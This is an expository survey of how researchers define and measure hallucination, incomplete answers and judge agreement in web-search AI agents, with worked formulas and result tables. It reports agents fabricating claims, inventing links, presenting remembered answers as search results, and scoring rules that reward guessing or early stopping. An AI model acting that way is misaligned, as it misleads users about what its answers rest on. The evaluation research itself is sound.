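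FIBA's table on that page goes back to 1960 and lists Japan as the host in 1971, 1979, 1991, 1999 and 2007, and as the runner-up in 1969, 1975, 1979, 1983 and 1997. If the judge has the whole page, the printed rule makes "Japan" an incorrect answer, not a hallucination. An agent could also easily misread the table and find "JPN" by slipping from the 2025 row to the 1997 row in the second-place column.

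The published label is defensible if the judge sees only the critic's notes and these contain just the 2025 row, the only text the paper reproduces next to the example. But relying on the notes can also hide a hallucination. If the critic invents the name and writes "Japan came second", the judge will find Japan in the "gathered text" and has to reject the hallucination label.

The rule is also biased toward agents that read more. An agent that has opened fifty pages about Asian basketball will have seen the names of nearly all the national teams, so almost any team it names in a fabricated answer will appear in the text. A new version of an agent that reads more pages could therefore seem to hallucinate less while fabricating answers just as often.

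Conversely, an agent that misreads a page can give an answer that appears on no page. Suppose a question asks how many professors a department lists, and the agent counts 41 when there are 43. If the number 41 isn't on any page, the answer is a hallucination under the rule, even though the agent miscounted the right list. Wang and colleagues call counting mistakes "arithmetic hallucinations". They credit the drop in V-GEMS's hallucinations to its counter and to the score used to determine when to read a page as an image. Neither tool is designed to stop a model from answering from memory instead of from the page, so some of the errors they counted as hallucinations were probably miscounts or misreadings.

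### One answer under several definitions

Other researchers use "hallucination" for different failures. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) uses it only for an answer that directly contradicts the retrieved text. The agent in that study searches a store of past conversations instead of the web. The paper calls an error a retrieval failure if the search finds too little to answer the question, and a utilisation failure if the search finds something relevant but the agent still answers wrongly.

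Across nine versions of the agent and 1,540 questions, hallucinations occurred on 0.4–1.4% of the questions, utilisation failures on 3.9–8.1% and retrieval failures on 11.4–46.3%. The hallucination rate is low partly because of how hallucination is defined. The agent has instructions to say when the retrieved text is insufficient but to try its best anyway. If it then makes up a name, the name usually doesn't contradict the retrieved text, so the error counts as a retrieval failure.

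Yu and colleagues use the term "synthesis hallucination" for content in long reports that the retrieved sources support only weakly. It typically appears when the evidence is incomplete and the agent fills the gap with what its model learned in training. Their judge found it in 25 of 100 reports by Open Deep Research and 80 of 100 by Step Deep Research. It was the only fault in 60 of Step Deep Research's reports. Yu and colleagues think Step Deep Research invents data to complete the sections a report is supposed to have.

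In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) define fabrication as any claim that the evidence in the trajectory doesn't support, whether the evidence refutes the claim or doesn't address it. They group these two cases together because earlier work found the distinction highly subjective. Their definition therefore doesn't make the distinction that Wang and colleagues try to make.

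The broadest definition comes from Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, who study agents that operate apps and websites through the screen. An action *a* is a hallucination if the agent prefers it to the best available action *a*\* and the difference in value is larger than a tolerance δ:

π(*a* | *s*) > π(*a*\* | *s*) and *Q*(*s*, *a*\*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) > δ

Here *s* is what the agent has seen so far, π is the probability that it chooses an action, and *Q* is how well the task is expected to go after that action. Faulty logic and misjudging how two items on the screen relate both count as hallucinations. A mistake that nobody could have avoided with the same view of the screen doesn't count.

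The table applies these definitions to the answer "Japan came second", first when the agent has read FIBA's whole table of past editions, and then when it has read only a page that mentions neither Japan nor the result.

| Definition | Agent read the whole table | Agent read nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, labelling prompt | Incorrect answer | Hallucination |
| Wang and colleagues, appendix | Hallucination | Hallucination |
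| Yuan and colleagues | Hallucination, though utilisation failure also fits | Retrieval failure |
| Yu and colleagues, if the answer is part of a report | Probably not a synthesis hallucination, since no evidence was missing | Synthesis hallucination |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fabrication | Fabrication |
| Jin and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination, since the agent should have kept looking |

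The labelling prompt conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' definition in both situations. An agent that often contradicts the pages it reads would look unreliable under the definition and fairly honest under the prompt. The opposite would be true of an agent that guesses when it has found nothing.

The published rates also have different units. Yuan and colleagues give a share of questions, Yu and colleagues a share of reports, and Zhan and colleagues a share of individual claims. This alone can produce large differences, because a single unsupported claim is enough to flag a report. If each claim had a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the probability that a report with 50 claims contained at least one would be

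1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The same agent would then have a hallucination rate of 2% when counted by claim and 64% when counted by report. The rates of 1.4% and 80% in the two papers therefore don't show that one agent fabricates more than the other.

### Hallucination at four points in a run

Zhan and colleagues also look beyond the final answer. They study deep research agents, which plan, search and summarise repeatedly before writing a report. Their taxonomy, PING, is named after the four types of hallucination it covers:

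- **Propagation.** The agent plans a step on the basis of something it hallucinated earlier.
- **Intent.** The agent's plan departs from the user's request or ignores one of its conditions, for example by searching for jobs without the requested restriction to full-time ones.
- **Noise-induced.** The agent has retrieved relevant evidence but neglects it in favour of less useful material.
- **Grounding.** The agent makes a claim that its evidence doesn't support (fabrication), or cites a document that doesn't support the claim (misattribution).

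To measure these, language models first split each run into individual claims and actions, and the user's request into individual conditions. The software checks each claim against the documents the agent cited for it, or against everything retrieved so far if the claim has no citation. It splits the documents into passages of 15 sentences and picks the five most relevant. A small model trained to detect whether one text follows from another accepts the clearest cases, and a larger language model checks the rest.

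Claims that fail this check get a second one. If a claim in the report has a citation, the software looks for support in all the other retrieved documents. Finding some makes the error a misattribution, and finding none makes it a fabrication. A claim from an intermediate step can also pass as a reasonable inference from earlier supported claims, or as common knowledge. The grounding score is

(fabricated claims + misattributed claims) / all claims

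The noise score works on groups of similar passages, ranked by their relevance to the request. Each group that the agent ignored adds a penalty:

penalty = size of the group × number of lower-ranked groups the agent used / rank of the group

Ignoring a group of four passages ranked second, while using three lower-ranked groups, would add a penalty of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6. The software divides the sum of the penalties by an estimate of the worst possible sum, so the score lies roughly between 0 and 1.

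Zhan and colleagues tested six systems on 100 requests. The table leaves out planned actions that departed from the request. These made up less than 4% of actions in the five systems whose plans were visible.

| System | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Conditions ignored | Actions built on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
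| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

No system did best on every measure. OpenAI's agent ignored the fewest conditions but had the second-highest rate of fabrication. Salesforce's agent had little trouble with noise, perhaps because it retrieved less, but ignored over a quarter of the conditions and often cited the wrong document.

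These rates are higher than a typical user would see. The researchers kept the 75 existing requests on which two other agents had hallucinated most, and added 25 whose conditions they had altered so that no answer existed. The fabrication rate may also be too high because the researchers reconstructed the runs from what each product displayed. If an agent read a page that its interface didn't show, a claim based on that page would look unsupported. But the judge is instructed to accept ambiguous claims, which lowers the rate.

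The claim checker matched human labels for 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia, and for 87.3% in a set of scientific claims. For the other parts of the method, two annotators checked 20 runs in three rounds, and the researchers revised the method's prompts after each round. The share of checked items with a discrepancy fell from 71% to about 4%. The researchers seem to have reused the same 20 runs in each round, so the method may do worse on new ones.

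PING's main advantage is that it can show how an early invention affects later steps. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first third of the run. For example, an agent may invent a detail in its second summary and then copy it into the report. A judge who sees only the report and the web pages can tell that the detail is unsupported, but not that the agent invented it long before writing the report.

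The drawback of Zhan and colleagues' framework is its very broad definition of hallucination. An agent that overlooks a useful passage or forgets a condition hasn't necessarily stated anything false, and its error might count as missing information under the five-category scheme. Zhan and colleagues advise against adding the four scores together because they measure such different things. They also say that the framework locates hallucinations in the agent's work but doesn't identify their causes inside the model. For instance, it can't establish that an unsupported name came from parametric knowledge.

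### True answers without support

An unsupported answer can be true. Suppose an agent opens only the table of past editions, which doesn't list the MVPs, and answers that Australia won and Jaylin Galloway was the MVP. Both statements match the reference answer, so the answer gets no error label. If the agent had recalled LeBron James as the MVP instead, that claim would have been equally unsupported, but the answer would have counted as a hallucination.

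The number of hallucinations therefore depends on how good a model's memory is as well as how often the model relies on it. If an agent answers a share *m* of questions from memory, and a share *a* of those answers is correct, its rate of wrong answers from memory is

*m* × (1 − *a*)

In an invented example, one agent answers 40% of questions from memory and is right on 90% of those, which gives 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Another answers only 10% from memory but is right on 40% of those, which gives 6. By this count the second agent appears to fabricate more, although it relies on memory a quarter as often. The first will probably do much worse on recent events or obscure facts its training didn't cover.

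Some schemes do cover such answers. Zhan and colleagues would count the claim about Galloway as a fabrication even though it is true, unless the judge accepted it as common knowledge. Liang and colleagues have a category called "unsupported answer", which covers guessing, filling in facts from memory and answering without a chain of evidence. Annotators use it only when no more specific cause fits. But their collection contains only failed runs, so it excludes true answers that lack support. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (Wu, Gao and Yang, 2026) does label correct runs, including those in which the agent presents a remembered answer as the result of its search.

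Memory could account for many correct answers on existing benchmarks. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports how recent models performed without any tools, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp questions this way. The average across six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%.

These figures show what the models could answer from memory, but not whether they relied on memory when they could search. An agent may think of the right name first and then find a page that confirms it, so its answer is supported. This seems to be common. In every model whose runs the researchers examined, more than half of the search queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result.

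### Changing the page and running the agent again

An evaluator can test whether an answer came from memory or from a page by changing what the agent reads and seeing whether the answer changes. The simplest change is to remove the evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* did this with BrowseComp-Plus by deleting all the documents that supported the answers and leaving the irrelevant and misleading ones. The models could still search.

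The average score fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with the evidence removed, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. This doesn't fit a simple account in which memory overrides whatever the agent reads, because the models should then have scored about as well as they did without tools. The researchers conclude that agents use search to confirm their own guesses, and that when they find no confirmation, misleading documents draw them away from correct guesses. Some agents may also have declined to answer, which would lower the score without any fabrication.

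Removing evidence can show that a correct answer depended on it. When Wu, Gao and Yang replaced the images in their questions with blank ones, 206 of 208 previously correct runs failed. For a wrong answer, the evaluator also needs to know what the model would have said from memory. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), researchers tested this by first asking each model the question five times without search and recording its first wrong answer. In later runs they gave the model either an excerpt that settled the question or a neutral one, and counted repetitions of the recorded answer separately from other mistakes.

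If a model repeats its recorded mistake after reading an excerpt that settles the question, the mistake likely came from memory. If it gives a different wrong name that appears in the excerpt, it probably misread the text. Some runs also included the recorded answer as a hint. A model may repeat that answer just because it was given the hint, so the runs without hints are a better test of memory.

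The evaluator has to change the right part of the page. Suppose an agent reads FIBA's table and answers "Japan", and the evaluator suspects that it read the 1997 row.

| Change | Expected answer if "Japan" came from memory | Expected answer if the agent read the 1997 row |
|---|---|---|
| Take away all web access | Often "Japan" | Any team, or no answer |
| In the 2025 row, replace China with Lebanon as runner-up | "Japan" | "Japan" |
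| In the 1997 row, replace Japan with the Philippines as runner-up | "Japan" | "The Philippines" |

To tell whether an agent fabricated a wrong answer or misread the page, the evaluator has to change the text that the agent may have misread. Changing the correct entry doesn't separate the two explanations, because the agent wasn't using that entry in either case. When the answer is correct, changing the correct entry does show whether the agent read it or remembered it. An agent that reads the altered 2025 row will answer "Lebanon", while one that answers from memory will still say "China".

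Altering evidence, like removing it, requires a fixed collection of documents. If several pages state a fact and only one is changed, a careful agent may notice the conflict and rightly ignore the changed page. The change may also lead the agent to search for something else and read different pages. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), which describes experiments that alter a Wikipedia agent's search results, points out that each new query depends on everything the agent has read so far.

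To test only the reading, an evaluator can keep all the gathered text fixed except the altered entry and have the model write the final answer again. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole search. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so each version of the page needs several runs.

The results may point to both causes. Suppose the agent answers "Japan" in 8 of 10 runs with the original table and in 4 of 10 after the evaluator replaces Japan in every past edition. The table then seems to account for about half of the "Japan" answers, and the rest come from another source, probably memory. The model may also be more likely to read the wrong row if that row contains Japan, because it already associates Japan with good results. A judge that has to choose between hallucination and incorrect answer can't record that both causes contributed.

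## Scoring answers that are incomplete or too vague

An answer can be true and come from the right page but still omit something the user asked for. "Australia won" is incomplete if the question also asked for the MVP, and "Jul 2023" is too vague if it asked for the day. Wang and colleagues give both answers 0 and classify the error as missing information or imprecision. Other evaluators use a rubric, a list of requirements that they score separately, so an answer that meets only some of them earns partial credit.

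Under strict marking, the label records the kind of fault an answer has, but not its size. A list with four of five papers and a list with one of five get the same score and the same label. A rubric measures the difference, but someone has to decide how many points each part is worth.

### A tree of yes-or-no checks

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark from Ohio State University and Amazon, has 130 tasks that require long searches on live websites. One is to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. Prices and stock change, so many of the tasks have no fixed reference answer. *Mind2Web 2* instead lists the requirements any correct answer must meet and arranges them in a tree.

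Each leaf of the tree is a yes-or-no check, such as whether the page the agent cites shows the stated price. One language model call extracts the relevant details from the answer, and another checks them. The average tree has 50 nodes, 34 of them leaves, and the largest has 603 nodes.

Every node is either critical or non-critical. If a critical node fails, its parent scores 0. Non-critical nodes allow partial credit. A leaf scores 0 or 1, and the score *s*(*v*) of any other node *v* follows from its children:

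- *s*(*v*) = 0 if any critical child scores below 1.
- *s*(*v*) = the average score of the non-critical children, if there are any and every critical child scores 1.
- *s*(*v*) = 1 if all the children are critical and all score 1.

In the furniture task, the budget is critical and the five pieces are non-critical. An answer that stays within the budget and has four suitable pieces scores 4/5 = 0.8, but one that exceeds the budget scores 0 even if all the furniture is suitable. The checks on the wardrobe are all critical, so a wardrobe that fails any of them gets no credit. Some checks also have a fixed order. If a task asks for a paper and then for its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the email address.

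The evaluation allows partial credit only where a partial result is useful to the person asking. An item that meets two of three conditions usually isn't useful, so it scores 0.

The same formula gives "Australia won" a score of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 if the winner and the MVP are both non-critical, and 0 if both are critical. Strict marking is therefore equivalent to treating every part as critical, and the disagreement is about whether half of a particular answer is useful. Well-informed people can differ on this. A human evaluator who reviewed 15 of the Mind2Web 2 rubrics agreed with all of them, but suggested minor changes to how strictly two of them gave partial credit.

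Rubrics like these take a lot more work than strict marking, which needs only a reference answer and one prompt. The benchmark took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task, even though a language model drafted the marking scripts.

### Checking the sources

Mind2Web 2 also requires agents to cite web pages for their claims. A model checks whether the text and a screenshot of the cited page support each claim. This check is critical wherever it is reasonable to expect a link. "Australia won" would therefore earn its 0.5 only with a link to a page that names the winner. An agent that gave the correct result from memory without a citation would score 0, whereas a judge given only the reference answer would accept it.

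The rule can also score a small mistake as a complete failure. Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, often opened the correct page but then gave the wrong address in its answer. In one task, the address differed from the correct one by a few words.

The evaluation treats cited pages as accurate and counts a claim as supported if at least one of them supports it, so a supported claim may be false. For example, one agent gave the year 2016 and cited two pages, one with 2016 and the other with 2017, and the claim passed.

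The evaluator tested the checks by repeating 720 of them by hand, and disagreed with the automated judge on 35. On review, the evaluator had made a mistake in 27 of these cases, and another disagreement came from the conflicting years. The judge was wrong in the other 7, or about 1% of the 720 checks. In four of those seven, the evidence was in a collapsed section of the page that the software hadn't opened.

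### Partial completion and full success

*Mind2Web 2* reports two figures for each system. Partial completion is the average score at the root of the tree, and the success rate is the share of tasks with a root score of 1. With both figures, one can also calculate the average score on the tasks that a system did not fully complete:

(partial completion − success rate) / (1 − success rate)

The researchers collected the answers between April and June 2025, so the table describes older versions of these products. The human participants attempted 30 of the tasks.

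| System | Partial completion | Success rate | Average score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI Operator | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The first three systems have the same partial completion, but Hugging Face's agent finished nearly twice as many tasks as ChatGPT Search, so it would be better for someone who needs a finished answer. ChatGPT Search took less than a minute per task, compared with almost 14 minutes for Hugging Face's agent, and might suit someone willing to complete partial answers themselves.

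Annotators then labelled the errors in answers to the 30 tasks by five systems and by people. An answer could receive several labels.

| Error | Definition | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Information not found | The agent says it could not find something. | Hugging Face's agent and Operator often failed some tasks completely. |
| Partly missing | The answer has fewer items or steps than the task requires. | Systems not designed for long research, such as ChatGPT Search, often stopped early. |
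| Criteria violated | The answer breaks a condition or contains a visible factual error. | This was common in every system and was people's most frequent error. |
| Invalid attribution | A link is expired, malformed or invented. | Operator had a high rate although it visits the pages. |
| Missing attribution | A claim has no link. | Operator often ignored the instruction to cite sources. |
| Synthesis error | The linked page has the information, but the answer misstates it. | ChatGPT Search and Perplexity Pro Search had particular trouble with this. |
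| Retrieval error | The linked page is irrelevant. | Agents sometimes found only similar pages and filled in the details themselves. |

ChatGPT Search listed Nobel Prize winners for 2004–2014 when the task covered 2004–2024, which is an example of partly missing information. Operator violated the task's criteria by producing a shopping list that cost $1,277.97 when the limit was $600.

The first two classes correspond closely to refusal and missing information in the five-category scheme. Annotators could use several labels, so an answer that omits half the items and invents a link gets a label for each fault. But Mind2Web 2 has no class for imprecision, and an answer that is too vague fails the relevant check.

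### Partial credit from a formula

AssistantBench gives partial credit without a rubric for each task. Yoran and colleagues score text by how many words the agent's answer shares with the reference answer:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

"Jul 2023" shares two words with "21 Jul 2023", so it scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.80. The table shows the scores for other versions of the date, calculated with the same formula.

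| Agent's answer | Is it true? | Score against "21 Jul 2023" |
|---|---|---|
| Jul 2023 | Yes, but coarse | 0.80 |
| 22 Jul 2023 | No | 0.67 |
| 21 July 2023 | Yes, and exact | 0.67 |
| July 2023 | Yes, but coarse | 0.40 |

The vague answer scores close to full marks, and the false date scores two-thirds. The correct date with the month spelled out scores no higher than the false one, because the formula compares words and treats "July" and "Jul" as different. Yu and colleagues handle such variations by allowing for aliases and formatting differences when they match short answers.

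For numbers, AssistantBench scores an answer *A*′ against the reference *A* by their ratio:

max{0, 1 − log(max(*A*, *A*′) / min(*A*, *A*′))}

The score reaches 0 when the answer is wrong by a factor of ten, which implies a logarithm to base 10. An answer of 1,000 when the correct answer is 1,200 scores 1 − log(1.2) ≈ 0.92. That seems reasonable for a daycare centre's tuition fee, because a rough figure still helps a parent plan. It is less reasonable for a count, because an agent that finds 41 professors in a list of 43 scores 0.98, almost the same as for a correct count. If an evaluator applied the rule to the year a university was founded, an answer of 1850 would also score 0.98 when the correct year was 1950.

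Some tasks require several named fields, such as a daycare centre and its price. AssistantBench scores each field, averages the scores first over the fields in the reference and then over the fields in the agent's answer, and combines the two averages into an F1 score. The table compares this method with strict marking and a rubric on the question about the FIBA Asia Cup 2025. The rubric has two non-critical parts and ignores sources.

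| Agent's answer | Strict marking | Rubric | AssistantBench fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia won. | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Australia won, and Xavier Cooks was the MVP. | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Australia won, and an Australian guard was the MVP. | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Australia won, and Galloway was the MVP. | Probably 1 | Probably 1 | 0.83 |

Only the field method gives the omission a higher score than the false name. But it gives a true but vague description the same score as a false name, and it deducts points for a surname alone. None of the three methods captures all the differences that would matter to a user.

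Much of the accuracy reported for AssistantBench comes from partial credit. The best system in the original test had an accuracy of 25.2%, but only 9.9% of its answers matched the reference exactly, so about 60% of its points came from inexact matches. Some of those answers may have been correct but worded differently.

Partial credit can also change which system seems better. Yoran and colleagues compared two systems on 31 questions from FanOutQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several Wikipedia pages. A model without web access scored 40.9% on average, while their browsing agent, SPA, scored 30.0%, even though SPA answered three questions completely correctly and the model answered none. The comparison of correct answers is unfair to the model because the researchers had excluded the questions it answered perfectly, but the results still show that a system can have the higher average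 score without fully answering any question.

### Where a missing item was lost

An agent may give an incomplete answer such as "Australia won" because it never opened a page with the missing item, or because it read the item and left it out. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) looks for both causes in the trajectory. It introduces Parallel WebBench, a set of 1,679 questions. A language model drafted 350 of them as tasks with several parts, and human annotators verified these and repaired some. The researchers trained WebExplorer-8B, a small open model, further and tested the results on 150 questions with a limit of 16 rounds.

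A run counts as a premature termination if the agent answers before using half of its rounds and its answer contains less than 60% of the required elements. It counts as a synthesis collapse if the agent retrieved at least 80% of the relevant facts but its answer still has an F1 score below 0.6. Among the imperfect runs of the three trained versions, 28–39% were premature terminations and 18–22% were synthesis collapses. A run can be both.

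These figures suggest that stopping early is the more common cause, but the definition doesn't account for which pages the agent opened, so some early answers may omit facts that the agent had read. The rate also depends on the round limit, because an agent that stops after six rounds counts as early under a limit of 16 but not under a limit of 8. One version ended prematurely in 10% of its imperfect runs with a limit of 8 rounds and in 39% with a limit of 16.

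Two runs show the difference more clearly. In one, the agent was asked for the Angry Birds animated series from 2022 to 2024 and stopped after 5 of its 16 rounds with two of the seven items. In the other, the agent had to list the submission deadlines for eight tracks of ICSE 2002, a software engineering conference. It found separate deadlines for the tracks, including 25 September 2001 for technical papers and 6 January 2002 for the doctoral symposium, but then wrote 21 October 2001 for all eight.

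More searching might have helped the first agent but not the second. The second answer also looks complete, since every field has a date. A judge using the five categories would probably call it an incorrect answer, because the date is on the page but belongs to other tracks. It scored 0.53 under element-wise F1, although only three of the eight dates were right.

An agent can also leave out information because it rejects evidence it has found. For one question, the agent had to find editorial roles connected with VLDB, a database conference, over six years. It repeatedly retrieved relevant roles but answered "not found" for every year because they did not match the wording it was searching for. A marker who saw only the answer would see a refusal, even though the trajectory shows that the agent had found some of the information.

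Partial credit may encourage agents to stop early when developers use it in training. The answer that listed two of the seven Angry Birds series received 0.78 out of 1 for correctness. The training formula compares each required item with the most similar item in the answer, so a missing title probably earned points for sharing words with a listed one. The agent received extra points for the format of its answer and its use of tools. In another run, these extra points gave an agent a total reward of 0.8 for an answer with no correct content.

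The researchers used partial credit because exact matching gave a score above zero to only 95 of 1,456 training samples, and a model learns little if nearly every attempt gets the same score. They recommend keeping partial credit but adding checks that the answer covers everything required and that the evidence supports it.

They also list stale evidence among the faults that can go unnoticed in a finished answer. An answer may have every required field but take one from an outdated page. Checking sources alone won't necessarily detect this, because an old page does support an old price. Mind2Web 2 saves the cited pages soon after the agent answers, so that later changes to a website don't make a correct answer look wrong. The evaluator still has to check that the page was current when the agent read it.

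### Listing too much

An agent can avoid omissions by listing everything that might be right. To measure both faults, let *G* be the set of items in the reference answer and *S* the set in the agent's answer. Recall is the share of required items that the agent found, and item-level precision is the share of its listed items that are correct:

recall = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

item-level precision = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*S*|

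This kind of precision measures correctness, not how specific an answer is. F1 combines item-level precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. If a question has five correct papers and the agent lists three of them and nothing else, its recall is 0.60, its item-level precision is 1 and its F1 is 0.75. If it lists all five plus five wrong ones, its recall is 1, its item-level precision is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67.

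The trained agents on Parallel WebBench had an item-level precision of 0.41–0.44 and a recall of 0.51–0.53. They omitted nearly half of the required items, and more than half of the items they included were wrong. Measuring only recall would miss the wrong items, which were the larger fault. Recall divided by item-level precision equals the number of items in the answer divided by the number in the reference answer (|*S*| / |*G*|), so the agents' answers contained roughly 20% more items than the reference answers.

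The five-category scheme has no category for excess items, and its marking judge could pass the list of ten papers, or an answer that names both Galloway and Cooks as possible MVPs. *DeepSearchQA* has a separate class for answers that contain every correct item and at least one wrong one. Its class for partially correct answers is less informative, because it includes both incomplete lists with no wrong items and incomplete lists with several.

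Recall requires a complete list of correct items, which evaluators often don't have. *Table-as-Search* (2026), a paper on agents that collect information by filling in tables, describes tasks for which compiling such a list is infeasible. It instead reports item-level precision for the details of correctly identified entries. An agent that finds only one entry can still get a perfect score on this measure if all of that entry's details are correct. Mind2Web 2 mostly avoids the problem by excluding tasks that ask for every item, unless a fixed source can confirm the full list.

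### How much detail a question requires

Scoring an answer as too vague requires a standard for how detailed it should be, just as scoring one as incomplete requires a complete list. The question is the clearest place to state that standard. For example, asking "On what date was the page last updated?" rather than "In which month?" shows that the answer must include the day. Wang and colleagues' question asks only "when", so the level of detail is set by the reference answer, which the agent never sees. If the reference answer had been "July 2023", the agent's answer would have been correct. Mind2Web 2 tries to prevent this problem by requiring task descriptions to state all criteria explicitly.

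A coarse answer is harmless if every possibility it leaves open would lead the user to the same decision. A user checking whether the Singapore school information is more than a year old usually needs only the month, but one comparing it with a notice from 15 July 2023 needs the day, because "Jul 2023" could mean before or after the notice. An evaluator can't tell from the word "when" alone which level of detail the user needs, and could either accept both or rewrite the question.

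The scoring rule also affects whether an agent should add detail that it isn't sure of. Suppose an agent knows that the page changed in July 2023 but not on which day. Under strict marking, "Jul 2023" scores 0, so even a random day, with a 1 in 31 chance of being right, has a higher expected score. Under AssistantBench's word-overlap formula, the honest answer scores 0.80, while a day that is right with probability *p* can expect

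*p* + (1 − *p*) × 2/3

This exceeds 0.80 only if *p* is above 0.4. An agent that guesses the day at random can expect about 0.68, so it does better by leaving the day out. But an agent that is 50% sure of the day does better by stating it, even though half of such answers would be false.

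## Whether different judges give the same error label

Most published counts of agents' errors come from a single LLM judge. *AgentVista* (2026), a benchmark of questions about cluttered real-world images, used Gemini 3 Flash to assign the error labels. *AgentVQA* (2026) used Gemini to sort the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed by a manual review of 100 of the labels.

Wang and colleagues report no human check of the labels for V-GEMS and no second judge. Another judge might produce different error counts from the same answers, and the paper includes no data for estimating how different they would be.

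### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same label. It can be high by luck. If two judges each call 95% of runs free of some fault, they will agree on most runs even if they choose the other 5% at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each judge kept its usual rate for every label but applied the labels at random. For a yes-or-no label that one judge applies to a share *a* of the runs and the other to a share *b*,

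*p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often. Researchers often call values from about 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and from 0.6 to 0.8 substantial, but these cutoffs are only conventions.

### Faults that a correct answer can hide

Wu, Gao and Yang measured agreement label by label in *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*. They ran four models on each of 200 tasks from MMSearch-Plus, a benchmark whose questions come with an image. The agents could search for text and images, read pages and crop pictures, with at most ten tool calls per run. Each of the 800 runs ended in one of four ways.

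| Model | Answered | Refused | Ran out of calls | Crashed | Accuracy when answering | Correct and free of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 136 | 0 | 46 | 18 | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 133 | 1 | 58 | 8 | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 124 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 61.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 3 | 14 | 8 | 22.9% | 22.3% |

In 4 runs the agent refused, while 228 runs ended without an answer because they hit the call limit or crashed. Counting every empty response as a refusal would raise the number of refusals from 4 to 232.

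An LLM judge read each run along with the question, the image and the reference answer. It decided whether the answer was correct and checked for six faults, and could flag several in one run. The last column of the table counts only correct answers from runs with no flagged faults. By these percentages, 16 of about 207 correct answers came from flagged runs, 9 of them by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To see how much the flags depended on the judge, the researchers had two more models label the same 100 runs, one from the first judge's model family and one from a different family. The table compares each model's labels with the first judge's.

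| Judgement | Meaning | Kappa, same family | Kappa, other family | Raw agreement, other family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | The answer matches the reference. | 0.916 | 0.817 | 98% |
| Modality shortcut | The agent hardly used the image. | 0.260 | 0.031 | 25% |
| Phantom grounding | The cited source doesn't support the claim. | 0.620 | 0.260 | 75% |
| Over-retrieval laundering | The agent searched repeatedly, then answered from parametric knowledge. | 0.565 | 0.301 | 66% |
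| Cross-modal contradiction | The answer follows a text that conflicts with the image. | 0.513 | 0.467 | 79% |
| Provenance hallucination | The agent invented a source, date or address. | 0.322 | 0.322 | 96% |
| Wrong evidence, right answer | The answer is correct but some of the evidence is false. | not given | not given | 99% |

The judges agreed well on whether an answer was correct, with 98% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.817. But these figures imply that they judged only about 6 of the 100 answers correct, so even this kappa depends on a few cases.

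They agreed much less about the faults. For the modality shortcut, the first judge and the judge from the other family gave opposite verdicts on about 75 of the 100 runs. With so little raw agreement, kappa can reach 0.031 only if the same judge flagged the run in nearly every disagreement, so one judge must have flagged roughly 75 more runs than the other. This is probably because the definition depends on whether an agent used the image "sufficiently", and the two judges applied very different standards for what was sufficient.

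This also makes the last column of the first table less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest gap between accuracy and flag-free accuracy and the highest rate of modality shortcuts. If many of its nine flagged correct answers have that label, a different judge could make the gap much larger or almost remove it.

Judges from the same model family agreed at least as well as judges from different families on every judgement that had a kappa value. Models from one developer may interpret answers in similar ways, so a second judge from the same family is a weak check on the first.

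### A kappa of 0.32 with 96% agreement

Provenance hallucination seems to have contradictory results, since the judges agreed on 96 of 100 runs but kappa was only 0.322. The explanation is that invented sources were rare. The figures fit a case in which one judge flagged five runs and the other flagged just one of those five:

| | Second judge: flag | Second judge: no flag |
|---|---|---|
| **First judge: flag** | 1 | 4 |
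| **First judge: no flag** | 0 | 95 |

The expected agreement is 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.941, so

κ = (0.96 − 0.941) / (1 − 0.941) ≈ 0.32

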